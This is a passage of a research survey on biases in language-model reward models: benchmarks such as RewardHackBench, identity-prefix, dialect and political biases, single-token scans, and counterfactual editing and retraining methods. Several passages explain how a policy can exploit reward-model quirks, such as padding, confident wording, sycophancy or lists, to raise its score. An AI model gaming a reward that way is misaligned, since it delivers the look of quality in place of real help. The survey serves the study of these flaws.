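reWordBench tests whether a reward model's judgement survives changes of wording. It rewrites the inputs without changing their meaning, so the ranking of the answers should stay the same. If a reward model prefers "eight" to "six" when the question is "How many legs does a spider have?", it should still do so for "A spider has how many legs?" A change in the ranking means that the model was responding to something other than the content. But a reward model that always prefers lists could pass this test as long as the rewording left the lists in place, so it doesn't replace RM-Bench.

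RewardBench 2 (2025) makes the comparisons harder. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores only 25%. Occasional errors also lower the score more. If its errors were independent, a model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 80% of the time would rank it above all three only 51% of the time.

It also includes ties, which are questions with several equally good answers. For "Name a prime number below 10", 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all correct and 9 is not. A good reward model should score every correct answer above 9 without large gaps between the correct ones. If a model scores "7" at 3.0, "2" at 1.0 and "9" at 0.5, it ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but at beta = 0.5 the undeserved gap of 2.0 between "7" and "2" would multiply the odds of "7" over "2" by about 55 relative to the starting model.

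Two benchmarks from 2026 test reward models for known weaknesses. RewardHackBench pairs a good answer with one that exploits a reward model's preferences, and measures how often the good answer scores higher. JudgeBiasBench tests whether a model still picks the better answer when a biasing feature is present. Liu and colleagues edited only the final layer of their five reward models, which raised the models' average accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by 6.9 points.

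In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both benchmarks to test reward models they had retrained to correct automatically detected biases. They report better resistance to reward hacking, with little loss of general ability on a third benchmark, JudgeBench. However, their training pairs contrasted a good answer with a worse one that had a superficially appealing feature added, much like the pairs in RewardHackBench. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on similar comparisons.

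### Removed or relocated biases

Accuracy on fixed pairs can be strong evidence that a bias exists. If a reward model ranks two answers correctly when their styles match but incorrectly when only the wrong answer is elaborate, style must have changed the result. Accuracy on fixed pairs is much weaker evidence that a correction has worked.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that three outcomes of correcting a biased reward model can produce identical results on a fixed set of prompts and answers, the audit distribution. The correction may have removed the bias, moved the reward onto another unwanted feature, or gone so far that true quality falls. Adding more measurements on the same answers doesn't distinguish these outcomes, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer, because a policy trained on the corrected scores will write different answers, which may combine features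 in ways the test never included.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can introduce another that paired tests miss. Suppose both answers in every test pair sound equally confident. One correction removes the model's bonus for length, and another does the same but adds 0.2 for confident wording. The added bonus cancels within each pair, so the two corrected models have the same accuracy and score gaps. But a policy can vary its confidence, and at beta = 0.1 the second model would make a confident answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to an equally good hedged one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

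## Biases about dialect, social groups, politics and values

Reward models also score text differently depending on who is speaking, in what dialect, and with which political views or values. People often disagree about what the right score would be, so each study has had to choose its own standard. With length bias, researchers know roughly what an unbiased reward model would do, because most readers agree that padding doesn't improve an answer.

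### The same content from a different speaker

The easiest case to judge is one where the answer stays the same and only the stated identity of the speaker changes. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." at the start of answers. They trained reward models from seven base networks, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and comments from Reddit advice forums, where upvotes determined which comment counted as better. They then calculated two quantities for each pair of prefixes:

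win-rate deviation = how often an answer with prefix 1 beats the same answer with prefix 2, minus 0.5

accuracy deviation = accuracy with prefix 1 on the better answer and prefix 2 on the worse one, minus accuracy without prefixes

A reward model that ignores the prefixes would score zero on both. For a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal-advice forum, the win rates were far from 50%:

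| Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | How often prefix 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | None | 99.4% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The reward model preferred answers with any of the identity statements to answers with none, so part of the effect is a general preference for commenters who describe themselves. On an advice forum, such people may often be speaking from experience. That doesn't explain why the model preferred "woman" to "man" nine times out of ten in otherwise identical answers.

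The prefixes could also outweigh the content of the comments. Without prefixes, this reward model picked the better comment 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse comment lowered that by 18 percentage points. For comments from a human-resources forum, adding "I am a man." to the better comment and "I am a woman." to the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

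Reward models trained on Anthropic's data instead favoured answers with no prefix and, less consistently, "I am white." over "I am black." Language models wrote the answers in that dataset, so a claim to be a man or a woman would look out of place. These results therefore don't support a general claim that reward models favour women or black speakers. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the prefixes are artificial. The prefixes show how a reward model reacts to identity statements inside an answer, which may differ from how it treats a user who mentions their identity in a question.

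Dialect is harder to isolate because it changes the wording throughout a text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English, often known as standard American English. They used grammar and pronunciation rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-code examples from RewardBench into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

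All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the examples translated into African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one example, a reward model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the text was in African American Language.

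Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. Cohen's d is a standardised measure of the gap between two sets of scores, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

A second test used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in African American Language, mostly tweets, along with human-written versions in mainstream English. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. Several of the gaps were tiny.

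The disagreement between the two tests weakens the case for a general bias against the dialect. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated text translated with these rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the penalty in the first test may be for awkward writing. The second test avoids that problem, but it has no prompts, and tweets are unlike the answers that reward models learn to score. Answers to ordinary prompts, written by speakers of both varieties, would be better evidence than either test.

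### Political views and training on facts

Opposing political statements differ in content, so a test for political bias cannot compare versions of the same answer. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in length and style. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The largest model had the largest gap, but the models also differed in training data.

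The annotators' political views might have caused this. To test that, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia, and questions that tend to elicit false answers, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

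The researchers checked two possible causes of the political lean. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training. The second was style, since false statements and right-leaning ones might share features such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a much simpler model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the everyday facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear match on the other three datasets.

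The lean varied a lot by topic. In the regression for the preference-trained models, which combines overall and topic-specific effects, right-leaning statements scored about 1.37 lower than left-leaning ones on climate change and about 0.13 higher on taxation. For the models trained on facts, which use a different scale, right-leaning statements scored 0.23 lower on labour unions and 0.15 higher on the death penalty.

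Scoring both sides equally is a reasonable standard for questions of value, but doubtful for questions of fact. If a right-leaning statement about climate change contradicts the scientific evidence, a reward model trained on truth should score it lower. This argument is weaker for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. A language model also generated the statements, and those for one side may have been more convincing. Fulay and colleagues warn that generated data can introduce such biases, and they leave the cause of the reward models' political lean open.

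### Scoring every one-word answer

Tests with matched texts can only find preferences that a researcher already suspects. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead scored every possible single-token answer to a question. They began with a question that calls for a value judgement: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then ranked every token in the reward model's vocabulary by the score it received as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model based on Llama 3, and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. Covering every two-token answer would take more than 16 billion scores, even with the smaller vocabulary.

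Researchers scanned ten high-ranking open reward models. Two small ones from the same developer produced noticeably different rankings. The one based on Gemma ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model ranked slurs and words for violence at the bottom, where the Llama model placed mostly fragments of computer code.

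Words for social groups also received some of the lowest scores. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" below almost every other token, including most of the meaningless code, and the Gemma model put "blacks" among its lowest. A likely explanation is that such words appear mostly in offensive training examples, which annotators reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. The scan can't confirm this, but a related search supports it. The researchers used an optimisation algorithm to look for the lowest-scoring short answers, and "Jews" turned up for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. If the scores reflected only a negative view of the group, the word would score high as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group.

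More common English words also tended to score higher, which suggests that the base model's familiarity with a word affects its reward. This was partly because positive words are more common. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the link was significant in five of the ten reward models for "greatest" and eight of the ten for "worst".

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. It had about 1.8 million votes on some 7,500 people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the volunteers and a reward model was 0.29, meaning they put about 64% of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the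 reward models' average rank was about 6,600th. Volunteers on a website don't represent the public, and they saw pictures and answered a differently worded question, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap for "Black people" is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone.

One-token answers leave out most of what a reward model normally scores, so they can't show whether a low score for "homosexuals" would carry over to a helpful paragraph about gay history, where the context makes the word appropriate. Many extreme scores also have no practical effect on a policy, because they belong to answers the starting model would almost never give, such as a piece of code. The researchers' algorithm found longer high- and low-scoring answers that followed similar patterns, but many were ungrammatical strings that an ordinary policy would be unlikely to write.

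### Preference data or the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggests that a reward model inherits some preferences from the network it starts from. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested this with established word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement and includes words such as "success" and "skills". Communion covers relationships and includes words such as "friends" and "love".

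Researchers tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is useful evidence because a reward model that favored certain words regardless of the question would rank them highly in both cases. The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43) and relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (on average, 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama).

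The researchers then looked at the language models themselves. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q the probability that Llama gives it, the score is:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

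The first factor stops very rare tokens from dominating. If Llama assigns a token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma assigns it one in a trillion, the log difference is 6.9, but the weighted score is practically zero. A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a log difference of only 1.4 but a weighted score of 0.35. By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. Among the tokens that favored Gemma, "Love" ranked second, after a marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

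These comparisons don't separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, because the developers of released reward models may have used different data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings, and repeated the token scan every 1,000 steps. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With a second dataset, they trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

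That figure doesn't apply to all reward models. Those based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues also used a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might remove more of the base model's influence.

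Kumar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about identity prefixes, that the bias came mainly from the preference data. Before any preference training, they prompted each base model to choose the better of two answers, and each had its own pattern of preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B favoured "hispanic". After training on the Reddit data, the reward models converged on similar preferences.

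The two studies may disagree because a reward model can learn different things from their data. Reddit comments often include personal details, so a reward model can learn from upvotes how to treat those details. Ordinary preference data presumably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is better than freedom, so training on them would leave the base model's leaning mostly intact. The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement, since each Reddit forum supplied only on the order of 10,000 examples. Neither study tested whether the content of the data does. A direct test would be to add a small number of preference pairs about agency and communion and check whether the gap closes.

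### Random prefixes as a correction

If the preference for an identity comes from the data, changing the data should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen prefixes on the two answers, and kept the original label. The prefix then gives no information about which answer was preferred, so a reward model that relies on it makes worse predictions, and training reduces this reliance.

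In tests with Llama 2 7B, prefixes affected accuracy much less after the change, and preferences between different identities fell close to zero, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa, though less than training with the matching kind did.

The corrected reward models clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the models recognising irrelevant text better, which is reasonable for an assistant that has no gender. But training on random prefixes should not teach a reward model that preference, so the method had some effect other than making the models indifferent to prefixes. Kumar and colleagues also did not train a policy with the corrected scores, so the limits that Lamparth and colleagues identified in tests on fixed answers apply here too.

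### When no score is neutral

Random prefixes work as a correction because it is fairly clear that two identical answers should usually get the same score, whoever wrote them. The right outcome is less clear for dialect. When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored an answer in mainstream English higher than one in the prompt's dialect, with effect sizes (d) between 0.34 and 0.85. A policy trained on those scores would learn to answer in mainstream English however the user writes.

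Some users may want a chatbot to reply in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They argue that the dialect's speakers should have the power to decide which one a chatbot uses, while recognising that those speakers don't all want the same thing. The drop in reward models' accuracy on text translated into the dialect is much easier to call a fault, because a reward model should be able to tell a safe answer from an unsafe one in either dialect. This assumes that the translations preserved which answer was better.

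There isn't even a disputed standard for agency and communion. Christian and colleagues compared two families of reward models. Their comparison shows that the base model matters, but not which family is closer to what people value. An LLM judge wouldn't settle the question, because it may share the reward model's leaning. The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' search for biases, which included prompts about political events and figures.

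Even if a reward model accurately reflects the balance of opinion among annotators, training a policy on it can exaggerate a modest majority preference, just as it does with length. If most annotators preferred an answer that praises love and a large minority preferred one that praises freedom, the policy could end up almost never praising freedom.

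## Controlled edits: testing and retraining with pairs that differ in one feature

A reward model's scores can correlate with a feature that doesn't affect them. Suppose a reward model ignores politeness but deducts 1.0 from any answer that contains typos. If 60% of the rude answers in a test set contain typos and only 10% of the polite ones do, the polite answers will score 0.5 higher on average. Anyone comparing these averages would conclude that the reward model favours politeness. Collecting more answers from the same source wouldn't help, because the rude ones would still contain typos more often.

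Researchers can adjust for typos if they think to count them, but nobody can list every feature of a text. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts, but the answers still differ in many ways. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, because if two versions of an answer differ only in politeness, any gap between their scores must come from politeness. The average gap over many pairs, called the average treatment effect, would be zero in this example.

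Making the pairs is the hard part, because researchers usually have a language model edit the answers, and the model often changes more than they asked for.

### Edits that reverse a choice

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used edits to explain a reward model's individual choices. They had GPT-4o edit both answers in a pair along 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. Each edit made the higher-scoring answer worse on one attribute or the lower-scoring answer better on it. They call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the model's choice and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which the edit reverses the choice.

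Two small reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. Edits to that answer suggested that their preferences depended on different features. Five edits reversed the first model's preference, including edits that made the answer less assertive or less appropriate in manner. Only two reversed the second model's preference, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that this model gave more weight to harmful and sensitive content.

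The flip rate is a rough measure of how much an attribute matters, because it also depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers a score by 0.6 reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 1.0.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure the average size of an effect and try to cancel the side effects of editing. They have a language model rewrite each answer to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. An invented example shows why:

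| Version | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Short | 2.3 |
| Second rewrite | Long | 2.4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that greater length lowers the score by 0.3. But the language model may also have corrected typos or tidied the phrasing while shortening the answer. Both rewrites include any such changes, so comparing them gives a better estimate of the effect of length, 2.4 − 2.3 = +0.1. The two long versions differ by 0.4, which is the effect of the tidying. The single-rewrite estimate combined the two effects (0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3) and so had the wrong sign.

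Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

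The method provably gives the right average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when adding the feature as when removing it. Second, the side effects must add to the score separately from the feature. This assumption would fail if a reward model penalised typos more heavily in long answers than in short ones.

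On several leading open reward models, simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. For OffsetBias, the retrained version of FsfairX, results from the double rewrite suggested that retraining had reduced length bias less than the simple comparison implied and might have introduced a penalty for complexity.

Singhal and colleagues found that training against their reward models made answers much longer, and later tests with double rewrites still found that reward models prefer longer answers more often than people do. Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of simple comparisons is therefore too strong as a general claim. The double rewrite can also understate the effect of length. In one of the published examples, a terse answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134,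 its lengthened version 0.174 and the reshortened version 0.163. The corrected effect is 0.010, compared with 0.040 from a single rewrite. But the reshortened version kept explanations that the original didn't have, so the second rewrite may not have fully undone the first.

The effect can also depend on which answers the researchers edit. Shortening long answers may change their scores less than lengthening short ones, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the bonus for length levels off. Reber and colleagues therefore report separate estimates for answers that originally had the feature and answers that didn't.

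### Five features compared with people's choices

Since people may also want a feature that raises the score, Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to make pairs for five features and then asked people to choose between the versions:

- **Length:** extra words that add little information.
- **Structure:** lists in place of ordinary prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms that the answer doesn't need.
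- **Sycophancy:** agreement with the user's framing.
- **Vagueness:** many broad statements in place of a few specific ones.

They made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. The researchers tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and calculated two rates:

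skew = share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people choose different versions

The second rate is needed because averages can hide disagreement. Suppose people prefer the sycophantic version in the first five of ten pairs, and a reward model prefers it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair.

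The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, the highest rate for any feature, but people liked the lists about as much. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. If the models' choices about jargon had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs at these preference rates, so the models predicted people's choices about jargon no better than chance.

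For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below people's, but the models still disagreed with the majority of annotators on about 40% of pairs. Some of that disagreement arises because the annotators disagreed with each other. The reported agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three annotators agreed on only about 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Votes on vagueness were more consistent, with about 57% unanimous, but the researchers cast those votes themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, and independent experts would have been a better check.

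Annotators had slightly favoured jargon in the reward models' training data, but on the edited pairs people clearly preferred the version without it. Jargon may have accompanied something annotators wanted, such as expertise, leading the reward models to reward the jargon as well. The comparison can't confirm this, because the annotators, questions and answers all differed between the two sets.

### An audit of five reward models

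Fein and colleagues used controlled edits to test four recent reward models and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. For their length test, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of school maths problems. They then had a language model make the correct solutions more verbose, which raised their average length to 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should score the original and verbose versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

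The table shows how often each reward model did so, along with results from the tests of hedging and sycophancy:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
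| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at similar lengths, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that one was much longer. The four newer reward models instead became less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers, a correction that may have gone too far.

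Correlation alone makes the same four models look biased towards length. On RewardBench 2, their scores had rank correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.47. But longer answers in that benchmark may be better on average, or may belong to prompts that get higher scores. A developer who saw only the correlation might add a length penalty and strengthen the models' existing bias against verbose solutions.

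The size of that penalty is uncertain, however. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context as well as more words, and the researchers rewrote each solution only once. The language model may also have introduced mistakes, which would justify a lower score.

#### Hedging and answer order

The hedging test changes very little text. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of questions covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They argue that a reward model should rank the possible answers in this order:

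correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is therefore acceptable, but it shouldn't be large enough for a wrong answer to score higher. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

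The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored the direct version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one, even when it had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. Training on these scores would discourage a policy from hedging even on questions where the reward model is unreliable.

To test for answer-order bias, the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model and the question set. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, the newer models tended to be more accurate if the correct one came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, this accuracy gap reached 24.3 points on maths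 questions but was absent on one of the other question sets. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers in training, so these results are better evidence of how fragile their judgements are than of what a chatbot would learn.

#### Sycophancy and model style

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to each question. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion meant reversing a correct judgement. The newer models agreed with wrong suggestions on 24% to 58% of questions, and with correct suggestions on 84% to nearly 100%.

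DeBERTa agreed with only 60% of correct suggestions, even on questions it had previously got right. Its judgements therefore seem to change with almost any change in the prompt, and this instability may explain much of its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions. Instability doesn't explain the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which agreed with nearly every correct suggestion and 58% of wrong ones. The content of the user's suggestion seems to affect its judgements, which helps when the user is right.

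The last test looks for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of 4,800 answers was under ten open language models, then calculated:

relative familiarity = log-probability per byte under one model − median for the other nine

An answer with high relative familiarity to a language model reads more like that model's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward had an average strength of about 0.1 for every reward model, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. But this test doesn't edit the answers, so if one language model's typical answers are also more accurate or detailed, the correlation would appear even in a reward model that ignores style. Rewriting the same content in different models' styles would be a better test.

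### Adding edited pairs to the training data

Developers can also use edited answers to retrain a reward model, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with preference pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena.

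Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results for individual features were uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew, in points | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
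| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Miscalibration for structure and sycophancy may have risen. The reward models hadn't favored either feature more than people did, so reducing their preference for these features moved them further from people's choices.

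The training pairs make this kind of overcorrection likely. The added feature, unlike the random prefixes of Kumar and colleagues, appears only in rejected answers, so the reward model learns to penalise it. That is reasonable for unnecessary jargon but risky for lists, which readers often like.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above people's 33.7%. The preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Scores on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. They didn't train a policy with any of the corrected reward models.

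### Separating length from content

Kim and colleagues designed an augmentation method specifically for length. From a large public collection, they sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant:

- **Same content, different length:** the model adds or removes filler and repetition.
- **Same length, different content:** the model removes details or substitutes other information.

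They used the first kind to find pairs in which length had determined the reward model's choice. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A at 3.0 and a short answer B at 2.5. If shortening A to B's length without changing its meaning lowers its score to 2.2, B now scores higher, so the original choice depended on A's length. The researchers counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the variants reversed the choice. By this test, 47% of the pairs were length-biased for a reference reward model with 3 billion parameters.

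For those pairs, they trained new reward models to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained the models to prefer each original answer to a version of the same length with worse content, so that the models would still learn to recognise quality. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

The new label, which prefers B to the shortened A, is questionable. The original labels favoured A in these pairs, and shortening is supposed to leave A's content unchanged, so the only evidence that B is better comes from the reference reward model. If that model judges content poorly, or if the shortening removed something useful, the new label may be wrong.

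Accuracy tests give little evidence that the new reward models judge content well. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, the starting reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time, and the fully retrained version 49.3%. This is a large reduction in length bias, but random guessing would score 50%. On the original RewardBench, the retrained model's average accuracy was 50.6%, also close to chance.

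The policies trained with PPO did much better than these figures suggest. On AlpacaEval, against answers from a Llama 2 chat model, retraining the reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and cut average answer length from 2,048 to 1,118. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length and won only 11.3% of comparisons. The pairs with degraded content may have taught the reward model something useful that RewardBench doesn't measure, but the researchers didn't test the two kinds of pair separately in policy training.

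### Re-pairing answers and editing by rubric

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for robust reward model, creates new training pairs without editing any text, by matching a prompt with answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt should beat one written for a different prompt, and two answers written for other prompts should tie.

If annotators usually chose long answers, length predicts the winner in the original data. The new pairs make length a less reliable predictor, because in them a short answer on the right topic beats a long answer on the wrong one. Ties have a target probability of 50%, so the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.81 when the two scores differ by 1.0 and about 0.69 when they are equal. Training therefore also pushes the reward model to give two irrelevant answers the same score, even if one is longer or has more lists.

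RRM works without anyone naming the unwanted feature, but a reward model could learn to ignore length only in irrelevant answers. It could still favour length in relevant ones, because the original pairs continue to reward it. Kim and colleagues also object that RRM doesn't control length directly and so may not separate it from content.

Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), edits the features that should matter. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a prompt good, such as accuracy or completeness, and then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model trains on pairs of original and edited answers, with the better one labeled as preferred. It also trains on pairs labeled as ties, in which the answers differ mainly in other respects, which should teach it to ignore those differences.

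The developer again doesn't have to name the unwanted features, but the list of good qualities has to be right. If the language model leaves out a quality that readers value, such as a helpful example, some of the ties may teach the reward model to ignore it.

### When an edit changes more than one feature

All these methods depend on knowing what an edit changed. If the effects of different features simply add up, the score gap between two versions is:

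score gap = sum over features of (reward for the feature × change in the feature)

The score gap between an answer and its rewrite shows only the combined effect of all the features that changed. Suppose a rewriter always makes an answer more formal when it makes it longer, and the reward model adds 0.5 for the extra length and subtracts 0.5 for the formality. The gap is zero, so the reward model appears to have no length bias. But a policy can gain the full 0.5 by writing long, informal answers. With a KL penalty coefficient of beta = 0.1, that would multiply the relative probability of such an answer by about 148.

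Rewriting twice cancels side effects that are present in both rewrites, such as corrected typos. It wouldn't reveal this problem, because the rewriter adds formality when lengthening the answer and removes it when shortening the answer.

Side effects of this kind probably influenced some of the published results. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of short labelled points. The reward models in that study strongly preferred lists, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for the format. The paper's prompt for removing list structure is instead an instruction to remove agreeable wording, with no mention of lists. This may be only a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the pairs meant to test list structure didn't isolate it.

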